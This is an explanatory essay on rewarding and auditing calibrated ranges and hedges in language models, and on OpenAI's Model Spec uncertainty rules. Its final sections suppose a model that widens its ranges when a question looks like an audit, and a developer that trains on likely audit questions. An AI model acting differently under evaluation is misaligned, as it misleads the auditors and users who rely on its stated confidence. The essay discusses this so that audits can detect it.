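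With Qwen3-4B, this improved the rank correlation between predicted and actual running times of GPU programs to 0.66, from 0.60 with a squared-error reward. Park and colleagues also report better-calibrated uncertainty. But each answer still contains a single number, so to get a range, a user would have to ask the same question many times and work it out from the answers.

The formula also rewards distributions that are slightly too narrow. Its second average includes the zero distance between each prediction and itself, so with 12 predictions it understates the spread by a twelfth. If the true distribution is normal, the distribution that scores best on average is about 15% too narrow, and its "90%" range would contain the truth about 84% of the time. Leaving out the zero distances would fix this.

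### Probabilities for bands, and confidence without a range

In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to predict how much faster one GPU program would run than another by giving a probability to each of eight speedup bands. This is closer to a stated range because neighboring bands can be combined. If three neighboring bands get 20%, 45% and 25%, together they form a 90% range.

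The reward combined getting the band right with either the Brier score or a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which penalizes near misses less than distant ones. Training with the Brier score reduced the model's calibration error from 44 points to about 34, while training with the distance-based score reduced it only to about 42. But this error covers only the confidence in the most likely band. A model could have learned to spread its remaining probability more sensibly, and so give better ranges, without reducing this error.

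*From Critic to Confidence* (Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues, 2026) takes the confidence from a second model instead of from the answer. The first model estimates the carbohydrates in a meal or the price of an appliance, and gets a higher reward the closer its estimate is. During training, the second model, called the critic, learns to predict that reward, and the researchers then use its prediction as the confidence. The critic's predictions ranked the estimates by likely error better than the first model's stated confidence did.

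The critic's number is an expected reward, though, not a probability. In the version with a bounded reward, an error of 7.5 grams earns about 75% of the maximum. A confidence of 75% could therefore mean that the estimate will certainly be off by 7.5 grams, or that it has a 75% chance of being exactly right and a 25% chance of being wildly wrong, and these two cases need very different ranges.

| Study | What the trained model gives | Range at a named level? |
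|---|---|---|
| *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* | Ranges at several levels | Yes, but it isn't a language model |
| Park and colleagues | One number per answer | No, but many answers can form one |
| Khan and colleagues | Probabilities for eight bands | No, but neighboring bands can form one |
| Dhaliwal and colleagues | One number, with confidence from the critic | No |

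None of the three language-model studies trained a model to write a range at a stated confidence level, such as 90%. A company may have done so without publishing it. For language models, then, the case for using the interval score as a reward rests on the score's mathematical properties and on results with related scores.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds an error rate chosen by the developer into a language model's training, but for right and wrong answers instead of ranges. The method finds the confidence threshold above which the model's current answers stay within that rate. Right answers earn more the further their confidence is above the threshold, and wrong answers earn more the further their confidence is below it. If gains and losses grow at the same rate, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns the most on average by claiming 100% confidence.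 The resulting confidence can help decide which answers to accept, but it doesn't reliably give the probability that an answer is right.

### When large quantities dominate

Qin and Andriushchenko used logarithms in QuantSightBench so that questions about large quantities wouldn't dominate the average score. The problem would be worse in training, because the score determines what the model learns. At the 90% level, the penalty is 800,000 points for a range that misses Montreal's population by 40,000 people, and 20 points for one that misses a football score by one goal. A model trained on both kinds of question would learn almost entirely from the ones about city populations.

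Some fixes that seem simple would remove the incentive to be honest. A common training algorithm divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, which puts questions about cities and football scores on the same scale but also shrinks the penalty for a miss. When a 90% range misses, moving the nearer end one unit toward the truth improves the score by 19, whereas when it hits, moving an end one unit inward improves the score by only 1. After the division, the two adjustments influence training about equally. In an idealized case where the attempts vary slightly and independently at each end, the adjustments balance when the ranges contain the truth only about 40% of the time. Damani and colleagues removed this division from their training for a different reason, which was that removing it might help the model learn from extreme errors.

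Dividing the score by the true value has a similar flaw, because the size of the penalty depends on the outcome. Dividing by something known beforehand, such as last year's population, and taking logarithms of positive quantities before scoring are both safe. Capping the penalty is unsafe, because all misses beyond the cap get the same penalty.

A reward with a fixed tolerance works only for quantities of similar size. Dhaliwal and colleagues used the same tolerance for grams of carbohydrate and for dollars, which suited their data. With house prices, nearly every estimate would be thousands of dollars off and get almost no reward, so the model would have little to learn from.

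### When the subject changes

Calibration learned on one subject carries over only partly. In the main experiment by Damani and colleagues, the calibration error rose from 3 points on HotpotQA to 21 on other subjects. For a model trained on mathematics, it rose from 10 to 25. Band and colleagues' simulated readers had an error of 11 points on trivia and 34 on biomedical questions. In most of these comparisons the trained models still did much better than models without calibration training, but a user who expected the same error on a new subject would be badly misled. Khan and colleagues tested their model on the same six programming tasks it had trained on, so their results don't show how it would do on others.

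Ranges could become miscalibrated even more easily when the subject changes. A model trained on city populations might learn that a margin of 5% on either side is usually enough, then apply the same margin to the price of oil. Training on many subjects should help, but a developer would have to keep some subjects out of training entirely to measure how much. Xu and colleagues list calibration under changed conditions among the problems for future research.

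Training on forecasts is also difficult because it requires known outcomes, which the model may already have seen. If it has memorized last year's population, the best range is a very narrow one around that figure, so the reward will train it to give very narrow ranges. Such ranges would be far too narrow for next year's population, which it has to predict. Developers can reduce this risk by training on questions that were resolved after the model's data ended.

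### Ranges that nobody asked for

A model could learn to give excellent 90% ranges on request and still offer a "plausible range" that means no more than before. The interval score needs a level, so it can't reward a range without one. Similarly, calibration rewards score only the number in a designated part of the answer, not the wording elsewhere. Damani and colleagues tested their trained models with the same instructions used in training, which asked for that number, so their results don't show whether the models would also use "probably" more carefully in ordinary conversation.

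Band and colleagues' results are more promising on this point. They asked the model only for a paragraph on a topic, and it hedged without being told to. It also hedged in biographies, which weren't part of its training. Because the reward depended on the whole text, it changed the model's ordinary writing.

A developer could try the same with ranges. The simulated reader would see a "plausible range" in an answer and state its own 90% range for the quantity, and the developer would use the interval score of the reader's range as the writer's reward. If the reader treats "plausible" as an even chance, the model would learn to use the word for ranges with about 50% coverage. This would still depend on real readers interpreting the word the same way, and the experiments on how people read bare ranges suggest that many wouldn't.

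A simpler option is to choose a default level, such as 70%, and score every unlabelled range at that level. The developer would then have to prevent the model from avoiding ranges. An interval score is never better than zero, so without a penalty for leaving out the range, the model scores best by never giving one. A fixed penalty would help, but the model would then give ranges only when its expected score was better than the penalty. Users would see ranges for easy questions but not for hard ones, where they need them most.

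## What AI developers' published rules ask for, and how an audit could check it

A developer that chose a default level for its chatbot's ranges could announce it in its published rules. OpenAI's main published rules are in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) has a section on expressing uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, the model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It should be more explicit when it is less sure or when a mistake would matter more.

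The same section tells the model to use conversational language and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless someone asks for them. When the model has a leading guess that could easily be wrong, it can write "I think", "I believe" or "It might be". For uncertain quantities, it should use round numbers and words such as "about", and it can give a range. In one example, a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. OpenAI approves of "100-150" and "over 100", but not "127".

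None of these phrases or ranges comes with a probability. An answer of "100-150" would satisfy the rules whether the model assigned it a 50% or a 95% chance of being right. GPT-5.1 followed the rules when it gave a "plausible range" for Montreal without a probability.

Another example shows how a single number can hide uncertainty. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer is "approximately 6,972,807", from a web search, while the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 is rejected as probably out of date. But the first figure is 14% higher than the second, and Paraguay is very unlikely to have grown that much in three years or less, so the two sources probably disagree about how many people live there. With a range of 6.1 to 7 million, the user would have known about that disagreement.

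### What the ranking rewards

The 2025 edition also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge.

To see why, give the five outcomes the scores R, r, 0, −w and −W, from best to worst, and let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Hedging has a better expected score than staying silent when

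p > w/(r + w),

and answering confidently is better than hedging when

p > (W − w)/((R − r) + (W − w)).

The three sets of scores below all fit OpenAI's ranking.

| Scores, from best to worst | No answer | Hedge | Answer confidently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | below 50% | never | above 50% |
| 2, 1, 0, −1, −10 | below 50% | 50–90% | above 90% |
| 10, 9, 0, −1, −2 | below 10% | 10–50% | above 50% |

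OpenAI adds that the ranking doesn't mean the model should avoid expressing uncertainty. But under the first set of scores, a model would never gain by hedging. Under the second, "I think" would mean a 50 to 90% chance of being right, and under the third, 10 to 50%. If OpenAI published its scores, "I think" would have a definite meaning that others could test.

The Spec's examples don't determine the scores either. On a hard mathematics problem, the Spec labels both a wrong answer with a caveat and an admission of failure "minor issues". But when a user asks for a hash (a string of characters computed from a piece of text), a wrong answer introduced by "I believe" is a violation.

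The ranking also treats all hedges alike, so it doesn't reward the model for distinguishing "probably" from "possibly". *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) describes a related problem by comparing two models that both give the correct option a 40% chance. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", while the other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". If both answered "It might be C", they would get the same place in the ranking, although the first model puts much more probability on wrong options.

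### How the rules have changed

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these values, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That principle supports both calibration and faithfulness, but it doesn't attach a number to any range or word.

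OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar" overall. But a revision like this could remove details such as the ranking and the advice against percentages, so they are best treated as the rules of October 2025.

Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with the Spec because the constitution emphasizes character and virtue more than rules of action. An auditor could still test Claude's ranges, because a record of how often outcomes fall inside them can show the confidence level they imply, whatever the constitution asks for.

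Published rules describe a goal that models may not meet. OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec that its models don't yet fully follow it, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out. In OpenAI's tests, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the Spec's full range of goals, so a model could score well and still hedge badly.

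Outsiders can run such tests too. *SpecEval* (2025) includes a test of OpenAI's rule that models should be "rationally optimistic". In the test, a student who keeps failing asks for a message guaranteeing success in next week's exams, and the model replies that success is "bound to come". That reply is enough to show a violation, but it would take more than one wrong answer beginning with "I think" to show that a model misuses the phrase.

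### An audit of unprompted ranges and hedges

The following audit is a proposal, not an established procedure. It combines statisticians' scoring methods with NOAA's practice of setting a level first.

1. The developer declares a default level for any range its chatbot gives without one, say 90%, and a short word scale, in which "likely" might mean 60–80%. It names the model version and any subjects it wants to exclude.
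2. Auditors write questions on several subjects that will have answers within weeks. They decide in advance which published figure will count and what qualifies as a range. ("Over 100" has no upper end, so the interval score can't handle it.)
3. They put each question to the chatbot in a new conversation, as an ordinary user would, without asking for a range or a hedge.
4. They keep every answer, including those with no range or hedge. People who don't know the outcomes record which hedge applies to which claim.
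5. Once the outcomes are known, the auditors calculate the observed coverage, the average interval score at the declared level and the share of "likely" claims that came true. They report each figure by subject as well as overall.

The fourth step would expose a model that gives ranges only when the question is easy. To catch a model that meets its stated confidence level by giving very wide ranges, auditors can compare its interval score with that of a simple rule, such as the latest figure plus or minus the usual change. For positive quantities of very different sizes, they should take logarithms before scoring, as in QuantSightBench.

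The questions have to resolve quickly because developers retire and update their models. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, almost two years before the release of the official figure needed to check its Montreal forecast. Smaller updates can also change how a model hedges. The release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant say that a March 2026 update reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". After a change like that, statements the model marks with "I think" could be right more or less often than before, even if the published rules stayed the same.

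### How many ranges the audit needs

Suppose the developer declares 90% and the auditors want to catch a model whose true coverage is 80%. They accept a 5% chance of wrongly faulting an honest developer, and want an 80% chance of catching the bad model. The usual approximation for the number of independent ranges is

n = [1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 69.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard normal curve for the 5% and 80% targets. The square roots measure how much hits vary from range to range at each level of coverage.

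With 70 ranges, the auditors would fault the developer if 12 or more missed. That would happen 4% of the time if the model's true coverage were 90%, and about 77% of the time if it were 80%. Using 78 ranges would raise the second figure above 80%. Detecting a smaller shortfall would take many more ranges, about 250 for a model with 85% coverage.

The model would pass with 59 hits out of 70, which is 84%, so passing doesn't prove that it reaches 90%. The auditors should publish the count along with the verdict.

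Auditors may also need many more than 70 questions. If the chatbot volunteers a range in only one answer out of five, collecting 70 ranges takes 350 questions. A separate verdict on each of ten subjects would require 700 ranges. It would also require a stricter threshold for finding fault in each subject, because ten tests with a 5% error rate have a 40% chance of faulting an honest developer at least once.

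Related questions make the problem worse. If the questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between hits in the same group, the auditors have to multiply the number of ranges by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose they ask about ten cities in each country, and the forecasts for each country rest on the same guess about immigration. With a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, so they would need about 260 ranges from 26 countries. If all ten ranges in a country always hit or missed together, they would need 700 ranges from 70 countries, and asking about one city in each would be just as informative. Asking the chatbot the same question ten times doesn't help either, because there is still only one outcome.

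Checking a word such as "likely" would take a similar number of answers. Auditors would need roughly 90 independent "likely" claims to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, how often such claims come true. With that many, they couldn't reliably distinguish a model that uses "likely" for 70% chances from one that uses it for 65% chances, but they could distinguish either from a model whose "likely" claims come true 40% of the time.

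### Finding a level that nobody declared

If the developer won't declare a level, auditors can estimate one from the same record. The simplest estimate is the observed coverage, which is the share of ranges that contain the truth. If 180 of 300 independent ranges do, the implied level is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 66%.

The interval score provides a second estimate. Auditors can look for the level at which making all the ranges wider or narrower by the same percentage wouldn't improve the total score. Widening every range by 1% adds 1% of the total width to the score. It also brings the ends of the missed ranges closer to the truth, by half of 1% of their width each. Since each unit of miss costs 2/α, the gain and the loss balance when

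α = (total width of the missed ranges)/(total width of all the ranges).

In the example of ten towns, the three missed ranges were 20,000, 5,000 and 10,000 people wide, and the widths of all ten added up to 150,000. This gives an α of 35/150, or 23%, and an implied level of 77%, compared with an observed coverage of 70%. The implied level is higher because the missed ranges were narrower than average. With only ten ranges, that difference means little, but in a long record a large gap would suggest that the forecaster was too confident when giving narrow ranges.

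An implied level is useful only if it stays about the same on new questions. Suppose two models each give 100 ranges on each of three subjects.

| Subject | Hits, model A | Hits, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 62 | 85 |
| Prices | 58 | 35 |
| Sport | 60 | 60 |
| All | 60% | 60% |

If each model's true coverage were the same for every subject, chance would produce differences between subjects as large as model A's about 85% of the time, and as large as model B's less than once in a billion times. Model A's developer could reasonably publish 60% as its coverage, and users could treat each of its ranges as slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Model B's 60% depends on the mix of questions, so a user who relied on it for prices would be badly misled.

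A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that coverage is stable. With 100 ranges per subject, the difference in coverage between two subjects is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Auditors should therefore decide beforehand how much variation they will tolerate. Measuring the difference to within 10 points would take about 185 ranges per subject.

Auditors should separately check whether wording affects coverage, the share of ranges that contain the outcome. They can ask the same 200 questions in two ways, such as "How many people will live there next year?" and "What's a plausible range for next year's population?" Only the questions where one range contains the outcome and the other misses it show a difference between the wordings. If only the second wording's range contains the outcome on 24 questions, and only the first's does on 8, coverage differs by 8 percentage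 points. If wording made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

If the level varies by subject, the developer might still be able to publish a separate figure for each one, provided those figures stay accurate on new questions. If coverage keeps shifting with small changes in wording or from month to month, the ranges have no definite level, and the developer should say so.

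### Would fixed meanings make chatbots worse?

OpenAI's 2025 advice to express uncertainty in conversational language is reasonable, because people don't usually attach percentages to casual remarks and a chatbot that did so in every sentence would be tiring to read. But a developer can declare a default confidence level for its chatbot's ranges without changing how the chatbot talks. The model could still write "roughly 4.5 to 5 million", and readers could look up what the range means.

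Few people would look up a default in a developer's documentation, judging by how seldom readers opened the IPCC's table, so it would help auditors much more than users. A number in the answer itself would be more useful to users making an important decision. OpenAI's rule of thumb supports this, because the difference between a 60% and a 95% chance often affects what someone should do.

A harder objection is that the right confidence level depends on the situation. Someone chatting about a road trip can use a driving-time range that is right half the time, but someone with a flight to catch needs an upper end that the drive will rarely exceed. A single default would serve one of them badly, and a thoughtful person would adjust the range without being asked.

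Given this objection, an auditor shouldn't treat all variation in coverage as a fault. A model with 50% coverage in casual conversation and 90% when a mistake would be serious may be doing what users want. Auditors can test for this by asking about the same quantity in both settings. But the reader still needs to know which level applies, so the better rule is to use the default in ordinary conversation and state the level whenever the model departs from it. The model can do this in natural English, as in "Allow up to five hours, which should be enough nine times out of ten."

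Models may also behave differently when a question looks like a test. Although a model can't control next month's prices, it can make its range more likely to include them by giving auditors a wider range than it gives everyone else. A developer could also train it on the types of question auditors tend to ask. Keeping the questions secret and changing them for each audit would reduce the risk from such training.

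For the first, auditors could compare the audit with ordinary use. Suppose the chatbot's ranges for city populations typically have a width equal to 8% of their midpoint in real conversations, but 14% in the audit. Unless the audit questions were harder, coverage in the audit would probably be higher than in ordinary use. Outside auditors would need the developer's help, since only the developer has the conversations, and the developer would have to protect users' privacy.

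According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Spec tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like an evaluation. OpenAI could add a similar rule that a model should give the same ranges and hedges whether or not the task looks like a test.
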